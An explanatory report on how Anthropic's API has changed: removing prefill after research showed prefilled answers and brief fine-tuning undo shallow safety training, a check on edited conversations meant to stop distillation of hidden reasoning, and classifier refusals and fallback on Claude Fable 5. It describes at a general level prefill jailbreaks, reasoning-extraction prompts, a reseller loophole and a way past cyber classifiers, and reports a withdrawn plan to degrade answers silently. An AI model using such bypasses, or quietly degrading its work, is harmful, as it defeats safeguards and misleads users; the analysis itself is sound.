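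In June 2024, Qi and colleagues confirmed that the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose quickly, from near zero to over 50%, as the researchers prefilled more of each answer. They also pointed out that Anthropic's API offered prefill and was open to the same misuse. Anthropic withdrew the feature twenty months later.

To fix this, they proposed training the model to recover. They wrote 256 examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. In half of the training cases, the refusal came only after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers to keep it useful. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer from Llama 2's chat model.

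| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The repair reduced the model's general quality only slightly. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Shallow training is also easy to undo. Six steps of further training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Qi and colleagues mostly prevented this with a training objective that kept the model's behaviour on the first five tokens close to the original model's. In their main comparison, the rate after training was 4.6% with this objective and 88.9% without it. A provider can impose such an objective on customers who fine-tune through its service, but people who have the weights can use an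 ordinary objective instead.

Later researchers have tried to extend the effect of training deeper into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) orders the training in stages. It reports that, between token positions 20 and 100, this suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training, averaged over three models, and that the models resisted prefill better. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) returns to the fine-tuning problem and protects a small set of tokens that matter most for safety.

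*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state may indicate harm deep into an answer, even if the model goes on writing. The researchers inserted the template's tokens for the start of an assistant turn partway through an answer and examined the internal state at those tokens. It clearly distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so more clearly the longer the answer had run. The answer's text gave a much weaker signal. Only someone who controls the server can use the chat template as a safety check in this way.

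*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety alignment of current models as shallow. Its design makes the model assess the request before committing to answer or refuse, which moves the safety decision away from the opening words of the response.

None of this establishes how deep Claude's safety training goes. Comparisons like Qi and colleagues' require the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which Anthropic doesn't provide to outsiders.

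### What Anthropic gave as its reason

Anthropic tells developers that its models are now intelligent enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most tasks that once used prefill no longer need it. That explains why developers can manage without the feature, but not why Anthropic removed it for those who still wanted it.

Anthropic comes closer to giving a safety reason in the system card, where it describes prefill as "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". But it attributes the removal only to "a change to our API" and does not say that misuse was the reason. By contrast, Anthropic explicitly links a later format rule, a check on the reasoning that customers send back, to illicit distillation (copying a model by training another on its outputs).

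Anthropic probably removed prefill at least partly because of misuse. It knew of the misuse and called it significant, and its official explanation would have justified discouraging prefill as easily as banning it. Anthropic may also have had an engineering reason, since a prefilled answer leaves no obvious place for the model to reason first. But Opus 4.6 doesn't reason before answering unless the customer turns that on, so this can't be the whole explanation.

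Anthropic also kept prefill for its own use. In one of its safety tests, an auditing model probes Opus 4.6 and can write the beginning of Opus's answers. Anthropic instructs the model that scores the results to disregard Opus's continuations of these openings on many of the criteria, because the public can't prefill answers. This is reasonable as long as the server reliably blocks prefill. Some of the published safety scores therefore apply to Opus 4.6 together with its API, and the model alone might do worse.

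### What developers got instead

Anthropic's suggested replacements differ in how much they guarantee:

| Use of prefill | Replacement | What makes it work |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed format such as JSON | Structured outputs | The server |
| Choosing a label from a list | Structured outputs, or a tool that accepts only those labels | The server, if the model uses the tool |
| Skipping the introduction | An instruction in the system prompt | The model's obedience, with clean-up by the developer |
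| Resuming an interrupted answer | Quoting its end in a user message and asking for the rest | The model's obedience |
| Repeating a reminder | Putting it in a user message or a tool | The model's obedience |
| Avoiding needless refusals | A clearer request | The model's judgment |

With structured outputs, the customer sends a schema, a description of the fields the answer must contain. The server then limits the model at each step to tokens that fit the schema, much as Moonshot's Enforcer limits tool calls. This is better than prefill for JSON because it constrains the whole answer, whereas a prefilled brace fixes only the first character. The feature left its test phase on January 29, 2026, a week before Opus 4.6 came out.

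The other replacements are weaker because an instruction only makes it likely that an answer will begin with particular words, whereas prefill guaranteed it. Anthropic's list doesn't include role-play, although the company generally advises describing the role in the system prompt.

Some developers found out about the change when their software broke. ProAndMax, in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, complained that there had been "No deprecation period, just gone" and published a wrapper that turns each prefill into an instruction in the system prompt. A user of the forum software Discourse asked in *Discourse AI* why its AI bot began returning the prefill error after it moved from Claude 4.5 to 4.6.

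The worst trouble seems to have been in Antigravity, Google's coding app, which offers Claude through Vertex AI. In *HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model*, a user reported that creating a file failed with Claude but worked with Google's own Gemini. In *Bug*, another user reported that Claude worked on a long task for several minutes and used up credits before the error appeared. This user suspected that Antigravity had added an unfinished assistant message to the history. If so, the server rejected a prefill that nobody had intended, because it checks only the request's structure. The error was still appearing in June, when *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* put the failure rate at over 70%, though this was one user's estimate. By then the rule was four months old, so the fault probably lay with Antigravity.

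Agno adds a user message to the end of any conversation that would otherwise finish with an assistant message. The request then passes the check, but Claude starts a new turn instead of continuing its earlier one.

### The reliability objection

*Don't Blame the Model* (2026), an essay that the technology publisher O'Reilly reprinted from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, argues that providers make their models less reliable by withholding controls. When an answer comes back in the wrong format or changes from one run to the next, the essay says the API is partly to blame, not just the model, because the API lacks helpful tools that anyone running an open-weight model has.

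Prefill is one of these tools. It lets a developer enforce a required opening, or keep the good part of a flawed answer and regenerate the rest. Another is the probability of each token. If the model assigns two labels almost equal probability, an application can send the case to a person. The third is constrained output in formats other than JSON. The technique behind structured outputs could also enforce XML, or allow only legal moves in a chess game. The essay calls the decision to withhold these tools "a policy choice, not a technical limitation".

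Withdrawing prefill was clearly a policy choice, since Claude's 4.5 models still accept it on the same API and Anthropic's auditor still uses it on Opus 4.6. The essay acknowledges legitimate reasons for the choice but argues that the model isn't the only defence. Many companies already run classifiers over incoming requests to catch injected instructions, and they could check prefilled text the same way.

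A classifier would let honest developers keep the feature, but attackers could keep trying until something got through. An outright ban takes almost no resources to run and leaves attackers no filter to get past, at least for this one technique. Anthropic now uses both. Its *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists biology and cybersecurity classifiers on a model that is also subject to the prefill ban.

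The essay also suggests a separate, more advanced API for developers who need these controls. A provider could limit this API to vetted customers, which would address much of the concern about misuse. Vetting would do less to prevent distillation, since a vetted customer could still use detailed outputs to train a rival model.

Structured outputs largely resolve the objection for developers who only want valid JSON. The objection is stronger for developers who need another format, or need to know how confident the model is, because Anthropic offers them no real equivalent.

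### Other controls that providers have withdrawn

Prefill was the first of several controls that Anthropic removed in 2026. OpenAI has removed one as well.

| Control | What it did | Withdrawal | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling settings | Made the choice of words more or less random | Anthropic, from Opus 4.7 in April 2026 | Technical: Anthropic recommends prompting instead |
| Forced tool calls | Made the model use a tool, or one particular tool | Anthropic, from Fable 5.1 in September 2026 | None in the release notes |
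| Token probabilities | Showed how likely the model considered each possible token | OpenAI, for its GPT-5 models; Anthropic never offered them | Outsiders point to distillation, a largely commercial concern |

Temperature is the best-known sampling setting. The model nearly always picks the most likely token at a low temperature, and picks less likely tokens more often as the temperature rises. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a customer changes the default, and in August Anthropic removed the sampling settings from its Python library. Many developers had set the temperature to zero to get the same answer every time. *Model Migration Guide*, a repackaged copy of Anthropic's instructions for switching models, points out that this never guaranteed identical answers.

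Forced tool calls were useful when a program needed a tool call and couldn't handle a written reply. On Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, a developer can still ensure that a tool's inputs have the right form, but can only ask the model in the prompt to use the tool. The reason for this restriction may be technical, because customers can't turn off reasoning on these models and a forced call might interfere with it. But customers couldn't turn off reasoning on Fable 5 in June either, and the release notes introduce the restriction only with its successor.

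The argument for withholding token probabilities is that they give someone copying a model more information than the finished text does. A rival model can then learn more from each answer, so copying takes fewer requests. Google still returns the 20 most likely tokens at each step, so the large providers evidently disagree about how serious this is.

The provider has not publicly given a safety reason for any of these three withdrawals. Fixed sampling settings might still make Claude safer, since varying them produced harmful answers from Llama 2 in more than half of Qi and colleagues' tests. But Moonshot also fixes two sampling settings on its API, for quality reasons, so the restriction alone is weak evidence of a safety motive.

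## Anthropic's rule against edited conversations, made to stop copying of its models

Anthropic gave no reason in its release notes for withdrawing forced tool calls from Claude Fable 5.1, but it explained another format rule introduced with that model. Since September 1, 2026, Anthropic's server has checked whether a customer has edited the earlier part of a conversation before sending it back. According to Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking*, the rule is meant to hinder illicit distillation, the unauthorised training of other models on Claude's outputs, which Anthropic's terms of service and usage policy already prohibited. The rule is the clearest example of an input format designed to enforce a term of service.

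### Reasoning that customers store but can't read

Claude usually works through a problem in writing before it answers. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the API returns an encrypted copy of this full reasoning in a thinking block. Customers can ask for a readable summary written by a different model, but no setting returns the original text. They pay for all of the original reasoning at the same rate as the answer.

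The API keeps no memory between requests, so the customer sends the encrypted blocks back with the rest of the history, and the server decrypts them for Claude to read. Encryption alone therefore doesn't keep the reasoning secret, because Claude could repeat the decrypted text in its next answer. The new check prevents customers from placing a block in an altered conversation to make Claude reveal its contents.

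A block passes only if the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message are the same as when Claude produced it. Anthropic's developer page *Preserved thinking* describes two further restrictions. Only certain other Claude models can read a given model's blocks. Some models' blocks stop working if the customer sends them from a different account, unless Anthropic treats the two accounts as linked.

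### A three-turn conversation

Suppose the cooking app runs on Claude Fable 5.2. A user asks for a dinner menu for six, then mentions that one guest is vegetarian, then asks for a shopping list. Claude reasoned before each of its first two answers, so the app's third request contains two thinking blocks. The first block depends on the system prompt, the tools and the user's first message. The second also depends on Claude's first answer and the user's second message.

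| What the app sends | What happens | What the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| The same history with the new question added | Claude can use both blocks | The blocks count as input, and the server can reuse its cached copy of the history at a much lower price |
| The same history under a changed system prompt | Error 400, or an answer without either block if the developer has chosen that option | Full price for reading the history again, and often for extra reasoning |
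| The same history from an unlinked account | The server drops both blocks and Claude answers without them | Nothing for the dropped blocks, but the answer may be slower and use more tokens |

If the app had changed only the second question, the first block would still be valid, because it came before the change.

Sending the rejected request again produces the same error. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* describes two ways to continue. The developer can remove the failing block and every later one, or set an option that makes the server drop them. The error message can also show what changed, such as the system prompt or a particular message.

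Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens, and $0.20 per million input tokens read from the cache. At those prices, reading a conversation of 100,000 tokens costs 2 cents from the cache and 80 cents without it. If Claude writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning to replace what it lost, that adds 20 cents. A changed system prompt would have made the cached copy useless even before the rule existed, so the rule itself adds only the 20 cents for reasoning.

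Changing models has much the same effect as changing accounts. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read blocks from Fable 5.1, so the server leaves them out without returning an error. If the conversation returns to Fable 5.1 with its history intact, that model can read them again. Anthropic restricts these transfers partly because its less capable models have weaker safeguards, so a stronger model's reasoning could be easier to extract through them.

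### New accounts first

Anthropic phased in the check by model and by the age of the customer's account:

| Model | Accounts created from August 31, 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Enforced | Not enforced |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Enforced | Enforced |

Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but Anthropic sells it only to organisations it has verified. The separate account restriction covers Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, regardless of the account's age.

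Anthropic first enforced the check on new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse there. On older accounts, the server recorded edits without acting on them unless the developer opted in. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* announced that future models would enforce the check for everyone, which happened with Fable 5.2 in November. It also warned companies whose software runs on their users' own accounts that they would probably test on an old account and find nothing wrong, while their newest users got errors.

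The delay gave honest developers time to adapt, but anyone copying Claude through older accounts can still edit conversations on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

### Why Anthropic objects to distillation

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accepts this use but objects to competitors distilling a company's models without permission.

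Anthropic objects to copying partly for safety reasons. It trains Claude to refuse help with biological weapons and cyberattacks and adds further safeguards, but a copy is unlikely to retain these protections. If the copier then publishes the weights, dangerous abilities spread beyond any government's control. Anthropic also objects for commercial reasons, since a rival can acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. It raises a national security concern as well, arguing that copying weakens American export controls on advanced chips.

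The safety argument depends on how much copying speeds up a rival. A company that developed the same abilities independently would also lack Claude's safeguards, and a company that copied the abilities could add its own safeguards. The commercial argument holds even if the copied model is perfectly safe, because the copier still saves money at Anthropic's expense. Both arguments support the same rule, so the rule gives little indication of which mattered more to Anthropic.

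Reasoning is particularly valuable to anyone copying a model because it shows the steps that led to an answer, which the answer itself may not show. Anthropic reported in February that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, had turned to extracting and reconstructing Claude's reasoning in a later phase of its campaign.

### The reported campaigns

Anthropic first accused three Chinese companies on February 23. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

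Later figures were much larger. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of generating 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. By September, Anthropic had attributed to Alibaba 151 million exchanges made between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two periods overlap, so the figures shouldn't be added. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) puts the total at nearly 200 million exchanges across five campaigns, and WDEZ reports that Anthropic accused seven labs based in China.

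*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. Tian regards the accusations as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and says distillation is common throughout the industry. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

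The accusation concerns fake accounts and the use of Claude without permission, so Tian's point about common practice doesn't address it. It is harder for outsiders to assess whether Anthropic identified the right companies. Anthropic says it relied on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It matched some of Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff, which would be strong evidence if others could examine it.

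EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that American agencies have made accusations too. Their September 8 advisory accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models. But the article notes that these disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The number of exchanges is a much better measure of how hard someone tried to copy Claude than of how well the resulting model performs.

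### Other ways to copy Claude

The check on edited conversations can't stop someone from asking Claude for its reasoning directly. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek had prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Such a request needs no thinking block or edited history, so it passes the check.

Anthropic uses refusals against this method. On Fable 5 and several later models, users who try to get Claude's internal reasoning into the visible answer may receive a refusal with the category "reasoning_extraction". Customers can ask the server to retry many refused requests on another Claude model, but not these. This safeguard depends on interpreting the request, which is hard because a teacher who wants a worked solution and a company collecting training data may write similar prompts.

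People copying a model can also still collect its finished answers. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with "complete and transparent reasoning", which looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from coordinated accounts. A rule about the structure of a single request cannot detect that pattern. Anthropic looks for it with classifiers and by comparing behaviour across accounts.

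The account restriction addresses a different practice, the purchase of other users' transcripts. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a trade-press report, mentions that some operators bought them from resellers. A buyer can still read the answers and train on them, but Claude will no longer read the transcript's encrypted reasoning in the buyer's account. The restriction also makes it harder for someone copying the model to continue old transcripts from a new account after Anthropic bans the original one.

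### What the rule breaks for honest developers

Developers often edit conversations for reasons unrelated to copying. A program that works on a task for hours may approach the limit on how much text the model can read, so its developer replaces the older turns with a summary. Anthropic calls this compaction and thinks it is probably the most common reason that customers have to change their software. If the developer keeps recent turns word for word, including their thinking blocks, the request fails because the summary has replaced the original messages before them. A request with only the summary and a new question passes because it contains no old thinking blocks.

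Some developers add a reminder for one turn and then delete it, or change the available tools between stages of the work. On Fable 5.2, a request can fail even when someone else made the change. Anthropic offers a connector for MCP, a standard for linking models to outside tools. An update to an outside server's tool list during a conversation counts as an edit unless the developer has frozen the list.

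Anthropic suggests a replacement for each common case:

| What the developer wants to do | What to do now |
|---|---|
| Summarise older turns | Let Anthropic's server do it |
| Add or remove tools | Use a new request feature that leaves earlier turns unchanged |
| Change the instructions | Add a system message at the current point in the conversation |
| Give a reminder for one turn | Add a system message that expires after that turn |
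| Remove a password or an injected command | Remove it together with every later thinking block |
| Continue despite an edit | Drop the affected blocks as a temporary measure |

These replacements cover most ordinary needs, although several were still in beta and availability varies by cloud platform. They also move more of the work of managing a conversation to Anthropic's server, which makes it harder for a developer to use the same code with several companies' models. Users of Anthropic's own products, such as its coding tool Claude Code, didn't need to change anything, but independent developers had to rewrite any code that edited earlier turns.

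The replacement for editing is least satisfactory when a developer needs to remove a password or an injected command. Removing it makes the conversation safer, but Claude has to continue without its later reasoning. Dropping that reasoning may be sensible anyway, because it could repeat the password or still follow the injected command.

Developers can at least see when the rule affects them. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had apologised for how it handled Fable 5's safeguards against use in developing advanced language models, and would make them visible. When the conversation check rejects a request, the developer gets an error and can usually find out why. But when the server drops a block because of the account or model, the request still succeeds, and the developer may have to turn on extra reporting to learn what is missing.

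### Resellers and cloud platforms

Anthropic applies the check to Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as on its own. An "account" is the customer's organisation on Anthropic's API, an AWS account on Amazon Bedrock, and a project on Google's Claude service. A company that divides its work among several Google projects could therefore lose reasoning when it moves a conversation between them, unless Anthropic treats the projects as linked, which it does automatically for those in the same Google Cloud organisation.

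Resellers created a larger gap. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one API and forwards each request to a provider of the chosen model. An early version of OpenRouter's *Claude Fable 5.1 Migration Guide* said that the check did not apply to its customers' requests, so edits that would fail on Anthropic's API would succeed through OpenRouter. This was probably because OpenRouter reached Claude through accounts created before August 31. If so, even a new OpenRouter customer could avoid the check because OpenRouter's own accounts were older.

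OpenRouter later changed this advice. Enforcement now depends on which provider serves the request. Some already return the error, and OpenRouter warns that the others could start at any time. The exemption was an unintended result of the phased rollout, and Fable 5.2 should largely end it because enforcement there no longer depends on the account's age.

A more lasting weakness of the account restriction is that it can't distinguish between a reseller's customers if the reseller sends all their requests through one account. A block that one customer produced could presumably work for another, provided that the rest of the conversation was unchanged. Resellers also make it harder to ban a particular copier, because Anthropic may not know who sent the request.

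### Whether copying has fallen

No public evidence shows that the rule has worked. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September report on abuse of Claude, covers a period that ended in August, when the check for edited conversations was about to begin, so its large figures for Alibaba can't show whether the rule works. Anthropic claims only that the rule "aims to make distillation campaigns more difficult".

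Another reason for caution is that the rule doesn't cover all of Anthropic's models. ClawBeat reports that the largest campaign targeted the reasoning of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, neither of which has the check. A similar campaign against them would face the same format rules as before. This matters less if copiers mainly want the newest model, as MiniMax's quick switch suggests, because Anthropic now enforces the check for every account on its strongest models.

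Anthropic could provide better evidence. Its server recorded edits on older accounts without blocking them, so the company could compare those accounts with new ones on the same model. It could also compare traffic on Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. But a fall in edited conversations might only mean that copiers had switched to asking for reasoning directly or to collecting ordinary answers. A better measure would be how much useful training data they still obtained, though Anthropic can observe only part of that.

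The main argument for the rule is therefore how it works. The rule reliably blocks one known way to recover hidden reasoning wherever Anthropic enforces it, and most developers can adapt. It probably makes copying Claude's reasoning more expensive, but a company willing to run thousands of fake accounts can still collect Claude's answers.

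## Claude Fable 5: classifiers in the request path and a government order to restrict access

Anthropic uses classifiers to restrict what people do with Claude. Its check on edited conversations does not depend on what a conversation is about.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and relied on classifiers more heavily than for any earlier model. Fable 5 combines these classifiers with the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies because of its hacking skills. Three days later, the US government decided the classifiers were inadequate, and by that night nobody outside Anthropic could use either model.

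### The path of a flagged request

Suppose the developer of the cooking app asks Fable 5 to break into the app's own test server, to see whether an attacker could. This is routine security work, but a criminal could send the same request and claim to own the server. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains what the API does with a request that a classifier flags:

1. The classifier flags the request before Fable 5 has written anything.
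2. If the developer hasn't turned on fallback, the API returns a response with no text, the stop reason "refusal" and the category "cyber". The status code is 200, which means success, so a program that looks only for error codes will miss the refusal.
3. If the developer has turned on fallback, the server runs the same request on another Claude model, such as Opus 4.8, and returns that model's answer. The response names the model that wrote it.
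4. For about an hour, the server tries to send later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model, since Fable 5's classifiers would probably flag them again.

Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may refuse too. Fable 5 can also decline a request in its own words because of its training, even if no classifier flags the request.

The classifiers keep running while Fable 5 writes. If one fires partway through and there is no fallback, the answer stops and the developer should discard whatever has arrived. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* dates this kind of interruption to the Claude 4 models. If fallback is on and the answer is being streamed, the second model continues from the text Fable 5 had already written. Anthropic's server can therefore still give a model a half-written answer to finish, which customers can no longer do.

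A refusal can carry one of five categories, or none. Fable 5 launched with three of them ("cyber", "bio" and "reasoning_extraction").

| Category | What the request might involve | Charge if Claude has written nothing |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Cyberattacks, such as writing malware | No |
| bio | Biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Developing competing AI models | Yes |
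| reasoning_extraction | Getting Claude's internal reasoning into the answer | Yes |
| general_harms | Other breaches of the usage policy | No |

In June, Anthropic didn't charge for any refusal that came before the first word of an answer. It now charges for these refusals in three categories to make large-scale attempts to bypass the safeguards more expensive, and says it chose categories where it measures few false alarms. Cybersecurity isn't one of them, presumably because that classifier still blocks too many legitimate requests.

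Anthropic's own apps switch the conversation to Opus automatically and notify the user. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back to Fable 5. Anthropic warns that the classifiers may fire again after switching back, because the original request is still in the conversation. Security professionals with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply to a verification programme.

Fallback also lets Anthropic set its classifiers more strictly. When a classifier wrongly flags a request to Fable 5, the user usually gets a somewhat worse answer from a model that was Anthropic's best public one two weeks earlier, which is much easier to accept than no answer.

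### Thirty days of stored data

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic doesn't store their requests and answers. They couldn't use Fable 5 under those terms because Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud platforms. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it kept the rule but allowed exceptions that it expressly authorises.

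Stored data helps Anthropic detect attacks that a classifier can't recognise from one exchange. An attacker might split a task into twenty innocent-looking questions, or try hundreds of variations on a jailbreak until one works. Anthropic can look for these patterns afterwards and use what it finds to improve the classifiers. It can also check which blocked requests were harmless.

Anthropic promises not to train new Claude models on this data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. A hospital or law firm that can't let a supplier store its text may still have to choose a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the policy has "real costs for us with customers".

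### The safety margin

Cybersecurity is hard to filter because attackers and defenders do many of the same things, so Anthropic doesn't try to block all of it. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. In this list, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

| Class of use | Examples | Intended treatment |
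|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a system by breaking into it, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

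The cooking app's developer falls into the second row. Anthropic blocks the request even though the developer has done nothing wrong. A security test differs from a break-in because the server's owner has permitted it, and the classifier can't verify that permission.

The third row covers requests that Anthropic blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A classifier makes mistakes near its boundary, so Anthropic sets the boundary well inside the range of harmless requests, and only requests that look very clearly safe pass. The margin also limits the damage from a weak jailbreak, because a prompt that gets slightly past the boundary may unlock only something in the margin, such as finding a simple flaw, and not the uses in the first two rows.

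Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It said this would frustrate users, but that it preferred an overcautious release to a later one.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even an accurate classifier blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and only 0.5% of the harmless ones. Then

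$$\text{harmful requests blocked} = 0.99 \times 100 = 99$$

$$\text{harmless requests blocked} = 0.005 \times 999{,}900 \approx 5{,}000$$

Only 99 of about 5,100 blocked requests, or 1.9%, are harmful, so a provider that banned every user its classifier flagged would mostly ban innocent customers.

A stricter setting blocks more harmless requests for each harmful one it catches. If Anthropic doubled the share of harmless requests it blocked and caught every harmful one as a result, it would block 5,000 more harmless requests to catch one more harmful request. That could still be worthwhile if that request would have helped someone attack a hospital network.

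These rates are invented, but Anthropic has measured some real ones for its Constitutional Classifiers, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, called the "constitution". In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) first tested a prototype that withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

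Cunningham and colleagues (2026) reduced both drawbacks in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their system screens all traffic with a test on the model's internal state that takes little compute, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which considers the request and the answer together. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The next table applies these rates to the same example, again assuming 99% detection and also assuming that all the refused traffic was harmless.

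| Share of harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (invented) | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.38% (2025) | 3,800 | 2.5% |
| 0.05% (2026) | 500 | 17% |

Even at the best of these rates, five out of six blocked requests are harmless. Some false alarms have little to do with the subject of the request. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* tells developers that the classifiers can mistake encoded data, such as Git commit hashes, for an attempt to disguise a request. These hashes are strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program's code.

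Fable 5's classifiers fire much more often than the ones in the papers. At launch, Anthropic reported that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and Anthropic deliberately sends most biology and chemistry questions to Opus. But they show how much more the classifiers cover since Anthropic moved from a narrow set of weapons questions to whole fields of work.

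Tests before launch suggest that the classifiers' broad coverage made attacks harder. Outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours in a programme that paid for successful attacks, and none found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a broad range of harmful uses. One testing partner sent harmful single-message requests, including some that used any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and found that Fable 5 complied with none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test, and Anthropic doubted that it could ever rule out universal jailbreaks.

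### Safeguards that users couldn't see

Anthropic tells users when a cybersecurity or biology classifier intervenes, but it launched Fable 5 with another safeguard that would weaken the model's answers without notice. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the model's 319-page system card, which says Anthropic would "limit Claude's effectiveness" if someone used Fable 5 to develop advanced language models, for instance to design the software that trains them.

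Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune. Nobody outside Anthropic could tell which requests were affected. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't know whether the problem was too hard for Fable 5, the question was badly worded, or Anthropic had degraded the answer on purpose. Users also couldn't report false alarms.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, he argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow down AI that improves AI, it should stop using its own best model for that work and let everyone else use it.

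Within two days, Anthropic abandoned the secrecy and switched to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. It would also give developers a reason on the API. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement to Wired: "We made the wrong tradeoff." Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. The restriction remains as the "frontier_llm" category.

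The complaint was justified, because a visible refusal lets an honest customer rephrase, appeal or go elsewhere. A hidden safeguard is harder to probe, which is probably why Anthropic tried it, but it also makes every other answer less trustworthy. Someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't have this worry in the same form, because the publisher can't alter the copy afterwards.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

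Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to Claude, found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Fortune (2026), citing two people familiar with Amazon, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, two days after the model's release, during a call about something else.

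Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning. On June 12, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Washington time and was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat," with no further details.

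The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. It treated remote use of a model as an export, an approach that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls novel.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An API request identifies the customer's account, but the person asking may be a user of that customer's app, whom Anthropic has never dealt with. Because Anthropic couldn't comply by blocking only some requests, it turned both models off for everyone. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the order. Older Claude models stayed available.

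### The government's reasons

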